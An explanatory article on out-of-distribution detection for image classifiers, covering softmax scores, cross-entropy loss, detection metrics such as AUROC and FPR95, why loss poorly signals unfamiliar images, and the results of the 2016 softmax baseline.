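# Why a trained classifier's loss is a weak signal of unfamiliar images, and how softmax confidence and ODIN were tested as detectors

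## What a classifier's loss is, and how a detector of unfamiliar images is scored

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. Its builders choose the list, collect labelled images for every class, and adjust the network until its answers fit the labels. In use, the network also receives images that belong to none of these classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier whose users upload selfies. The network has only food categories, so it assigns each selfie to one of them. Out-of-distribution detection means spotting such images so that the system can reject them or hand them to a person. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is a poor detector of these images, although it is an obvious one to try.

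### From image to loss

For every class on its list the network computes a raw score, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z_1 to z_K of K classes into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax outputs are positive, add up to 1 and keep the order of the logits. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through a classifier with three classes: cat, chicken and dog. For one image the logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, and their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35. Dividing each exponential by their sum, about 13.1, gives probabilities of 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog, so the classifier predicts chicken.

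The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 11.0, 12.2 and 10.3 would give the same three probabilities, because the gap of 1.2 between chicken and cat makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable as cat, however large or small the logits are.

The cross-entropy loss compares the probabilities with the true label. If y is the true class and log the natural logarithm, then

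loss = −log p_y = log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)) − z_y

If the image shows a chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.3, six times as much. A classifier that gave each of the three classes a probability of one third would have a loss of about 1.1 whatever the label. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a confident mistake has a far larger loss than a hesitant one.

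Training lowers the average loss over the labelled images in many small steps. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the chicken image, the slopes are 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. A training step raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two, cat more than dog because the classifier gave cat a higher probability. The slopes shrink as the probability of the true class rises, but they never reach zero, so the loss keeps falling after the classifier has the right answer.

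### New classes and new styles

An in-distribution image comes from the same distribution as the training images, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) image comes from a different one. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) introduced the detector ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. They assume that the network is trained on images from one distribution and tested on a mix of images from that distribution and another. The detector has to decide which distribution each test image came from.

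Even a new camera or a rainy day changes the distribution of images, so researchers separate two kinds of change, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines by what happens to the labels. Under covariate shift, the images look different but still show the training classes, and the relation between image and label stays the same. Under semantic shift, the images show classes that were absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives an example of each. A system that encounters a bicycle without having learned that class faces semantic shift. A system used at night faces covariate shift, since the classes may be familiar but accuracy will probably drop.

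The distinction matters because the two usually call for opposite responses. A classifier trained on dogs but not bicycles should decline to label a picture of a bicycle, but it should still label a blurry photograph of a dog "dog". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, therefore counts the blurry dog as in-distribution. It formally defines a distribution over images and their labels as OOD if practically all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. By this definition, cars are OOD for a data set of animals, since no animal data set pairs a picture of a car with the label "car".

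In most work on detection, an out-of-distribution (OOD) image is one whose class the network never learned, and "unfamiliar" is a plain word for this. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, uses the term more broadly, for any difference between the training and test distributions, including covariate shift. Yang and colleagues treat detecting new classes as the mainstream task but allow for exceptions, such as a medical classifier that should refuse any image that differs from its training data.

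### The image collections, near and far

Most experiments draw both their familiar and unfamiliar images from a handful of public collections. CIFAR-10, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, from airplane to truck, including 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 classes, such as otter, tulip and wardrobe. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) comes from *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* by Netzer, Wang and colleagues (2011). TensorFlow's catalogue of data sets lists more than 600,000 digits in it, cropped to 32 by 32 pixels. The most commonly used version of ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and 10,000 test images. LSUN (Large-scale Scene Understanding) has 10,000 test images showing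 ten kinds of scene.

Some pairs of these collections are much harder for a detector than others. CIFAR-10's "truck" class contains only big trucks, while CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks. A detector attached to a CIFAR-10 classifier should therefore accept a big truck and reject a pickup, even though both appear in similar small colour photographs. Telling house numbers apart from the CIFAR-10 classes looks far easier. Researchers call unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones near-OOD, and plainly different ones far-OOD.

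Papers differ in how they separate near-OOD from far-OOD data sets. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark suite, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) called data sets near-OOD if they differed from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD if they also differed obviously in style. For CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues sort data sets by content, counting pictures of specific objects as near-OOD and digits, textures and scenes as far-OOD. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too diverse for this rule to give a clear answer, so for ImageNet classifiers they sort data sets by how difficult they are for existing detectors, counting the harder ones as near-OOD. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) keep both of these rules in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Lower scores on near-OOD images are therefore a finding for CIFAR classifiers, but for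 ImageNet classifiers they follow partly from how near-OOD is defined.

In an application, unfamiliar images may be closer to the training images than near-OOD images are. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes the category "adjacent OOD" for images whose overlap with the training images is as large as possible. Its example is a facial-expression classifier that is given a face from its training data with an expression it was not trained to recognize.

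### A score and a threshold

A detector computes a score s(x) for each image x and compares it with a threshold τ. It accepts the image as familiar if s(x) ≥ τ and rejects it otherwise, so the score should be high for familiar images and low for unfamiliar ones. The simplest choice of score is the largest class probability, called the softmax score. The chicken image above has a softmax score of 0.69, so a detector would accept it with a threshold of 0.6 but reject it with a threshold of 0.8.

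The score is computed from a finished network, so the network doesn't have to be retrained. Researchers call such detectors post-hoc, to distinguish them from methods that change the training itself. Yang and colleagues point out that the cost of retraining can be prohibitive for a system already in production. Liang and colleagues also explain that once an image has passed as familiar, the original network classifies the original image as before. However, some familiar images will fail the test and get no answer.

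### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a bad measure of a detector of unfamiliar images. If one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, a detector that accepts every image is right 99% of the time but catches no unfamiliar ones. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) therefore uses measures that score familiar and unfamiliar images separately or that do not depend on a single threshold.

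Ten made-up scores are enough to show how the measures work:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.98, 0.80, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |

Familiar images are the "positive" class. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of familiar images that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepts. With the threshold at 0.90, the detector accepts four of the five familiar images, so the TPR is 80%. It also accepts one of the five unfamiliar images, the one at 0.98, so the FPR is 20%.

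FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the TPR is 95%, and lower is better. With only five familiar images, the TPR cannot be exactly 95%, so the detector has to accept all five. Accepting the lowest-scoring one means lowering the threshold to 0.60, which also admits the unfamiliar images at 0.98, 0.80 and 0.70. That one familiar image therefore raises the FPR from 20% to 60%. FPR95 is generally sensitive to the lowest-scoring familiar images, since they determine where the threshold falls. Liang and colleagues also report a "detection error", the average of the two error rates at the same threshold. One of those rates is always 5%, so the detection error adds no information to FPR95.

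AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. The table contains 25 such pairs. The familiar image at 0.99 scores higher than all five unfamiliar ones, those at 0.97, 0.95 and 0.90 score higher than four each, and the one at 0.60 scores higher than two. That puts 19 of the 25 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 76%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, that rates 70 to 80% as "fair" and anything above 90% as "excellent".

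AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so replacing every score with its logarithm would not change the 76%. The same holds for FPR95, as long as the threshold is also replaced with its logarithm.

Unlike the previous two measures, AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common unfamiliar images are. Recall is another name for the TPR, and precision is the share of accepted images that are familiar. At the threshold of 0.90, the detector accepts five images, four of them familiar, so precision is 80%. If there were 900 unfamiliar images for every 100 familiar ones, with TPR and FPR unchanged at 80% and 20%, the detector would accept 80 familiar and 180 unfamiliar images, and precision would fall to 31%. Random guessing gets an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives in the test, so an AUPR of 90% may be impressive or trivial depending on that share. In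 one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, a third of the images were familiar, so guessing would have scored 33% with familiar images as positives and 67% with unfamiliar ones. They report AUPR both ways.

### Which images count as positive

Papers differ on whether familiar or unfamiliar images are the positive class, and the choice changes what FPR95 means. Liang and colleagues count familiar images as positive, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). *MorphSNN* (2026) instead defines FPR95 as the share of familiar images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues treated familiar images as positive in the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, but Zhang and colleagues name unfamiliar images as the positive class in version 1.5.

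The reversal makes the same detector look worse on the ten scores above, raising FPR95 from 60% to 80%. To catch all five unfamiliar images, the detector must reject every image that scores 0.98 or lower, including four of the five familiar ones. AUPR, calculated by averaging the precision each time another positive image is included, is 77% with familiar images as positives and 82% with unfamiliar ones. AUROC stays at 76% because it measures how often a familiar image scores higher than an unfamiliar one, and that doesn't depend on which kind is called positive.

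A practical argument for counting familiar images as positive is that an operator can then set the threshold from familiar images alone, which are easy to collect. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar images requires a sample of images that nobody foresaw. However, the threshold can still be set from familiar images alone when unfamiliar images count as positive. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) counts them this way and reports the share of unfamiliar images caught when the detector wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones. Rejecting 5% of familiar images is the same as accepting 95% of them, so this share is 100% minus the ODIN paper's FPR95.

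## Why the loss does not separate familiar from unfamiliar images

The cross-entropy loss is a weak score for a detector. Training makes it low on familiar images, but it is not necessarily high on unfamiliar ones. The first of several reasons is that the formula includes a label.

### A new image has no label

Computing the loss −log p_y requires the true class y. An image that arrives in use has no label, and if its true class is not one of the classifier's classes, every label the classifier has is wrong. For a selfie sent to a food classifier, the formula gives one value with the label "pizza" and another with "soup", but neither is the loss on the selfie because both labels are wrong.

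A detector based on the loss therefore has to get a substitute label from the network itself. The simplest choice is the class that the network predicts. This class has the largest probability, so

predicted-label loss = −log(largest p_j) = −log(softmax score)

The chicken image's softmax score of 0.69 gives a predicted-label loss of 0.37. An image with a higher softmax score always has a lower predicted-label loss, so the two measures rank images identically and have the same AUROC and FPR95. Thresholding this loss therefore gives the same detector as thresholding the softmax score, and every published result for one applies to the other.

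Substituting the predicted label for the true one also removes the loss's sensitivity to confident mistakes. If a classifier shown a picture of a dog gives "truck" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, the true-label loss is 4.6 but the predicted-label loss is only 0.01. The largest of K probabilities is never below 1/K, so the predicted-label loss never exceeds log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes.

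Another substitute averages the loss over all labels and weights each label by the network's own probability for it. The result is the entropy of the prediction:

H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

For the chicken image it is about 0.82. With two classes, entropy and the softmax score give the same ranking, but with more classes they can disagree. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 have an entropy of 0.69, while 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225 have an entropy of 1.00, so the second prediction has both the higher softmax score and the higher entropy. The practical difference is small. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, found an average AUROC of 88.4% for entropy and 87.7% for the softmax score with networks trained on five collections of small images. (Giving every label equal weight yields yet another score, which matters for how ODIN works.)

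### What training leaves open

The network estimates the probability of each class given the image. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, cite the standard result that the expected loss is lowest exactly when these estimates equal the true probabilities. The expected loss is an average over the training distribution, so an image that never occurs there does not affect it, whatever the network outputs.

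Two networks can have the same training loss but differ in how well they detect unfamiliar images. Suppose each image is a single number x, with training images of class A at x = 1 and of class B at x = −1. In the first network, A's logit minus B's is 4x everywhere. The second network has the same logits between −1 and 1, but the difference shrinks to zero by x = 2 and x = −2 and stays zero beyond those points. Both networks give the right class a probability of 0.982 on every training image, for a loss of 0.018. At x = 10, far from the training images, the first network's logits differ by 40 and its predicted-label loss is practically zero. The second network gives each class 50%, for a predicted-label loss of 0.69, so only the second would make a useful detector.

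*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) reports that real networks trained on the same data can also give the same unfamiliar image a low entropy, a high one or anything in between. The paper connects this to ensembles, which average the probabilities of several separately trained networks. Suppose one network gives an unfamiliar image 99% for class A and another gives it 99% for class B. The average is 50% each, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network alone has an entropy of only 0.06. For an ambiguous familiar image, both networks might give 50% to each class, so the average and each network all have an entropy of 0.69. The disagreement between the networks identifies the unfamiliar image, but the entropy of either network alone would rank it as the more familiar of the two. The paper proves more generally that if two images have equal entropy under the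 ensemble but its members disagree more about one of them, at least one member has a lower entropy on that image.

The loss also carries no estimate of how common an image is. The probability of an image x together with its label y splits into two factors:

log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y given x)

Cross-entropy training fits only the second term. If white chickens are a thousand times rarer than brown ones but just as clearly chickens, the ideal loss is the same for both.

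Even a perfect estimate of p(x), the density of familiar inputs, would not necessarily be the best score for detecting unfamiliar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each input by the true p(x) gives an AUROC of about 86%. Treating smaller numbers as more familiar gives 92%, because the unfamiliar inputs tend to lie on one side. The best score depends on the ratio of the two densities, but nobody knows the density of unforeseen images.

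Li and colleagues extend the argument to a network's features, the numbers in its last layer before the logits. Separating cars from trucks does not require features that distinguish dogs from both. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily, and a detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The logits are computed from the features, so no score based on the logits can separate two images whose features coincide.

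The best reply comes from Pearce and colleagues, who argue that training constrains a network more in practice than the toy case suggests. They describe a deep network as a filter for features that distinguish its classes. An unfamiliar image usually contains few of these features, or odd combinations of them, so its logits tend to be smaller and more even. To test this, they trained a network on black-and-white digits of 9 by 9 pixels and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence looked like noisy digits.

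The last layer also affects detection. In trained networks, the weights that turn features into logits point in roughly evenly spread directions, one per class, which leaves a large low-confidence region between the classes. Pearce and colleagues froze these weights in worse arrangements and trained the rest of the network on three classes of handwritten digits. Accuracy stayed at about 99.5%, but the networks became much worse at detecting pictures of clothing. Their loss was also higher, so training to a low loss indirectly favours a network that can detect some unfamiliar images. However, the filter works only on images that lack the features of the known classes, so it can fail on a dog when cats are a known class, because the two share many features.

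### Ambiguity and novelty

Some familiar images are hard to classify. A handwritten digit may look equally like a 1 and a 7, so even the best possible classifier gives each a probability of 50%. The loss on that digit is then 0.69, whichever label is correct. If the same classifier gives a picture of a shoe a 99% probability of being a 7, the predicted-label loss is 0.01. A detector that rejects images with high loss would therefore reject the digit before the shoe.

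Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty about the label of an ambiguous image, and epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data. More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. Further training on halfway digits would leave the prediction at 50%, so better training cannot remove the overlap between ambiguous familiar images and unfamiliar ones.

In *On Pitfalls in OoD Detection*, Kirsch, Mukhoti and colleagues (2021) argue on these grounds against using entropy as a detector. They point out that the usual benchmarks hide the problem because their makers selected clear images. Dirty-MNIST, which they created, adds many ambiguous digits to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When Mukhoti and colleagues used it to compare digits with pictures of clothing, entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but the clothing had entropies across the whole range.

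Confusing the two kinds of uncertainty also lowers accuracy when a network helps choose its own training data. Mukhoti and colleagues used networks to choose digits for labelling from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Accuracy never rose above about 50% when the digits were chosen by entropy, but it reached 70% with 240 labelled digits when they were chosen for their unusual features.

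One objection to Kirsch and colleagues is that many data sets contain few ambiguous images. Pearce and colleagues limit their defence of softmax confidence to such data, and Mukhoti and colleagues agree that entropy is a good measure of novelty where ambiguity is known to be low. In their tests with CIFAR-10, which has few ambiguous images, as the familiar data, entropy had an AUROC of 94.4% against house numbers and 89.4% against CIFAR-100. Their alternative, which estimates the density of the features, scored only a few points higher, at 97.9% and 91.3%.

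Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its classes. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and compared them with pictures of classes outside ImageNet. Scores based on the logits had an AUROC of only about 60% on this comparison. Detectors also mistook unfamiliar images for familiar ones. Images of striped textures got the same range of confidence as ImageNet's own images, so the detectors performed close to chance. Across 14 ImageNet networks and several unfamiliar data sets, logit-based scores had an average FPR95 above 60%.

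Wrong labels in the training data add to the overlap. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when classifiers are trained with noisy labels, familiar images misclassified with low confidence score in the same range as unfamiliar ones. Training methods that are robust to bad labels can improve accuracy without removing this overlap.

Li and colleagues conclude that such detectors measure how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose, when they are supposed to determine whether the image comes from another distribution. They doubt that larger networks will solve this problem. As a benchmark, they trained a simple detector on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even when it used features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on new classes resembling ImageNet's was more than five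 points below perfect.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by whether it discards wrong predictions, wherever the image came from. *OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* takes a similar position. By this standard, rejecting the halfway digit is reasonable, since the classifier would get it wrong half the time. But the shoe classified as "7" with 99% confidence is still a wrong prediction that gets through, so this standard resolves only one of the two errors.

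A stronger reply is that a score can help detect unfamiliar images without measuring unfamiliarity directly, as long as the two are correlated. The filtering that Pearce and colleagues describe explains why they often are, and Li and colleagues themselves call the softmax score "still highly competitive" with newer detectors. Their argument implies a limit on how well such a score can perform, which is lower when the unfamiliar images share features with the known classes. Some poor results also come from faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "unfamiliar" images included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

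### Growing logits and overconfidence

Once the network classifies a training image correctly, there is an easy way to lower the loss further, which is to multiply all the logits by the same number. The chicken image shows the effect:

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of chicken | Loss if the label is chicken | Loss if the label is dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.9 |
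| 5 | 0.997 | 0.003 | 9.5 |

The predicted class is the same in every row. Larger logits raise the loss on misclassified images, but a large network eventually gets almost all of its training images right, and from then on larger logits lower the average loss.

Guo and colleagues linked this to poor calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. On CIFAR-100, a small network of an older design was close to calibrated, but a network with 110 layers had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Late in the training of a similar network, the share of test images it misclassified fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less reliable and the loss on those images got worse.

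In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) tracked the length of the logit vector (the square root of the sum of the squared logits) as a network trained on CIFAR-10. The length kept growing, both for CIFAR-10 images and for images of house numbers that the network never trained on. They show one familiar and one unfamiliar image that both get a softmax score of 1.0 after rounding.

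An overconfident classifier can still be a good detector, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. With two classes, multiplying every image's logits by five changes the scores but not their order. Overconfidence hurts detection when the logits of unfamiliar images grow at least as much as those of familiar ones, or when so many scores round to exactly 1 that they can't be ranked. With more than two classes, multiplying all logits by the same factor can also change the order, so dividing them by a temperature can help or hurt a detector.

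Wei and colleagues changed the training loss so that it no longer rewards large logits. Their method, LogitNorm, divides the logit vector by its own length and by a constant before the softmax. For CIFAR-10 the constant was 0.04, so every image's scaled logit vector has length 25, and the loss can fall only if the logits change relative to one another. With the softmax score still as the detector, the average FPR95 over six unfamiliar data sets fell from 49.5% to 15.7%. With CIFAR-100 it fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, but only from 81.1% to 80.2% on one collection of scenes. Growing logits thus account for much of the softmax score's weakness on CIFAR-10 and less of it on CIFAR-100.

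LogitNorm requires retraining the network. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) instead normalizes the logits of an already trained network, to catch misclassified images. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two ways in which LogitNorm makes the network's features collapse, and proposes a modified version. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks and found that many of the detectors get worse when the training differs from the standard recipe.

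Neural networks are no longer generally overconfident on familiar images. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) counts recent networks, especially non-convolutional ones, among the best calibrated, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that current networks tend to be underconfident on ImageNet. However, good calibration on familiar images does not guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that, after temperature scaling removed differences in overall confidence, calibration got worse under distribution shift for every network it tested. When an image belongs to an unknown class, every prediction is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence would be zero, but a ten-class network's highest softmax probability cannot go below 0.10.

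### ReLU networks far from the training data

Many image classifiers consist of linear steps and ReLUs, functions that replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such networks give high confidence far from their training data, because multiplying almost any input by a large enough number brings its softmax score as close to 1 as one likes.

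The proof relies on a ReLU network being piecewise linear. The input space divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region the logits are Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class and a is a list of constants. The theorem requires that V does not have two identical rows in any region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks it.

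As α grows from zero, the point αx moves along a ray from the origin through the input x. The regions are convex, so the ray never returns to one it has left, and there are finitely many of them, so it eventually stays in one. In that last region, each class's logit changes linearly with α. For almost every x, one class's logit has the largest slope, so its margin over every other logit grows linearly and the class's probability approaches 1.

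A network with one input, x, and two classes, A and B, shows both the theorem and its exception. B's logit is always zero, and A's logit is max(0, x) − 2 · max(0, x − 3).

| x | A's logit | Predicted class | Softmax score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | A | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 10 | −4 | B | 0.98 |
| 20 | −14 | B | 0.999999 |

Beyond x = 3 the network is linear, and after the tie at 6 its confidence in B keeps growing. If the training images all lay between 0 and 6, they don't support this confidence. Below zero, both logits are constant, so V has identical rows there and the score stays at 0.50 no matter how far the input is from zero.

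Radial basis function networks, by contrast, become less confident far from the training data. Their logits are weighted sums of terms of the form exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), each of which shrinks towards zero as x moves away from the training example x_l. Far from all the examples, every logit is therefore close to zero and every class gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues calculate how far away the input must be for this to happen. With two classes, γ = 1 and weights that differ between the classes by a total of 10, both probabilities are within one percentage point of 50% once the input is about 2.5 units from the nearest training example. High confidence far from the training data thus depends on the type of network and is not an inevitable result of cross-entropy training.

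Hein and colleagues note that rescaling by temperature, as in ODIN, cannot fix these cases. Dividing the logits by T makes the winning class's lead grow T times more slowly, but it still grows without limit. In the example, T = 1,000 lowers the score at x = 20 to about 0.50, but at x = 14,006 the score is back at 0.999999. For any temperature and any threshold below 1, some inputs far enough out will score above the threshold. ODIN's input perturbation does not help either, because it moves the image toward higher confidence.

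The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and so cannot grow without limit. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit protects a classifier. They multiplied images of random noise until the network's confidence reached 99.9%, which for CIFAR-10 took a median factor of 8.1, and then cut all pixel values back to the permitted range. For networks trained on each of four data sets, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%. These images are strange, though, because at a factor of 8.1 about seven in eight pixel values end up at the maximum. Pearce and colleagues object that inputs with enlarged values are the natural outliers in a low-dimensional diagram but rarely arise with photographs.

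A further experiment by Hein and colleagues supports this objection. They trained networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted to maximise their confidence. For the CIFAR-10 network, the share of overconfident predictions on enlarged and clipped noise fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. AUROC against house numbers rose from 85.0% to 98.1%, but it did not improve against CIFAR-100, whose unfamiliar photographs resemble the training images (85.6% before, 85.2% after).

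The theorem does not cover some newer designs. Layer normalization, for example, rescales the values within a layer to a standard mean and spread, which is not a piecewise linear operation. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that a single layer normalization step keeps a network's expected output within fixed bounds, however far the input lies from the training data. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to predict numbers with a squared-error loss, so it does not carry over directly to image classifiers. Bounded outputs can also still allow high confidence, since a lead of 10 between two logits already gives a softmax score of 0.99995. They also show that networks with layer normalization can reach the lowest possible training loss and still have unlimited outputs elsewhere, so the bound depends on how training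 proceeds.

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each cause of failure matters on ordinary images. They trained networks on each of five small-image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Entropy's average AUROC was 11.6 points short of perfect. Replacing entropy with an estimate of feature density recovered 4.2 points, which they attribute to extrapolation and ambiguity together. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of familiar ones, although this figure also includes any error in the density estimate. With networks first trained on ImageNet, the density estimate came close to a perfect score, but the task there was as easy as telling flowers from satellite photographs.

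## The softmax baseline of 2016

Before 2016, several results had given researchers reasons to distrust softmax probabilities. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced meaningless images that classifiers label with near certainty. They began with random images, kept those with the highest probability for any class, changed them at random and repeated the cycle. After 200 cycles with a network for handwritten digits, the median softmax score was 99.99%, although the images looked nothing like digits. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. Images changed pixel by pixel reached a median of only 22% after 20,000 cycles, but images composed of regular patterns reached 88% after 5,000.

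In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) objected more generally that softmax outputs are "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". They sketched an example in which a classifier labels a point far outside its training data with probability 1.

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) tested a threshold on the softmax score. They used AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, and 80,000 test images, of which 50,000 were familiar, 15,000 came from categories outside its list and 15,000 were the meaningless images. With the best threshold, the classifier handled about 6,400 more images correctly than with none. Their own method, OpenMax, also measures how far an image's logits lie from the average logits of its predicted class, and it handled another 3,450 correctly. They called thresholding a "relatively weak tool". The test was harsh, though,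 because the meaningless images, nearly a fifth of the total, came from a search for high confidence, and a threshold on confidence can hardly reject those.

### The experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel agreed that softmax probabilities are misleading when read literally, but they tested whether the probabilities could still be used to rank images. Their detector applies a threshold to the softmax score, which is equivalent to applying one to the predicted-label loss. They tested it on finding the classifier's own mistakes on familiar images and on finding images from another distribution. They trained a small network with three 256-unit layers for handwritten digits and a much deeper 40-layer network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

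On the first task, AUROC is the chance that a correctly classified image scores higher than a misclassified one. It was 97% for the digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network misclassified 5% of its test images, and its average confidence in those mistakes was 80%. With errors as the positive class, AUPR was only 43%, compared with 5% for guessing, so these rare errors were still difficult to pick out.

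The second task used random noise and photographs from SUN, a collection covering 397 kinds of scene, as unfamiliar images for the CIFAR networks. For the digit network, it used handwritten characters from Omniglot, printed letters from notMNIST, black-and-white CIFAR-10 pictures and two kinds of noise.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Mean softmax score of unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
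| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST letters | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST digits | Black-and-white CIFAR-10 | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
| MNIST digits | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |

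The average confidence in these wrong predictions ranges from 56% to 92%, yet the ranking is much better than guessing in every row. For CIFAR-10 against SUN, AUPR is 89% with familiar images as positives and 97% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 33% and 67% for guessing.

The figures probably overstate the baseline's performance, because Hendrycks and Gimpel define the familiar group as correctly classified test images. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, so including them would have increased the overlap with the unfamiliar images. Elsewhere the paper mentions using all test images, but familiar images made up 49% of the noise test for CIFAR-10 and 43% for CIFAR-100, which fits the narrower definition. For CIFAR-100, that definition leaves out about a fifth of the test set.

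Pearce and colleagues later collected published results and found AUROCs between 75% and 99% for softmax confidence. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically improved on it by only one to five points. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) still describes the softmax baseline as a reference point.

### High confidence with a good ranking

Softmax confidence can help detect unfamiliar images even when they score high, as long as most familiar images score higher. Suppose five familiar images score 0.9999, 0.999, 0.998, 0.99 and 0.95, and five unfamiliar ones score 0.995, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.80. The unfamiliar images have an average confidence of 91.5%, but the familiar image scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, for an AUROC of 88%. A threshold of 0.5 would accept all ten images. A threshold of 0.985 would accept four familiar images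 and only one unfamiliar one, so even a score of 0.97 may be a reason to reject an image.

High softmax scores are close together near 1 because the softmax uses exponentials. With two classes, a score of 0.97 requires a lead of 3.5 between the logits, and a score of 0.999 requires a lead of 6.9. The second lead is about twice the first, but the scores differ by only three percentage points. The difference is easier to see in the losses for the predicted label, which are 0.030 and 0.001.

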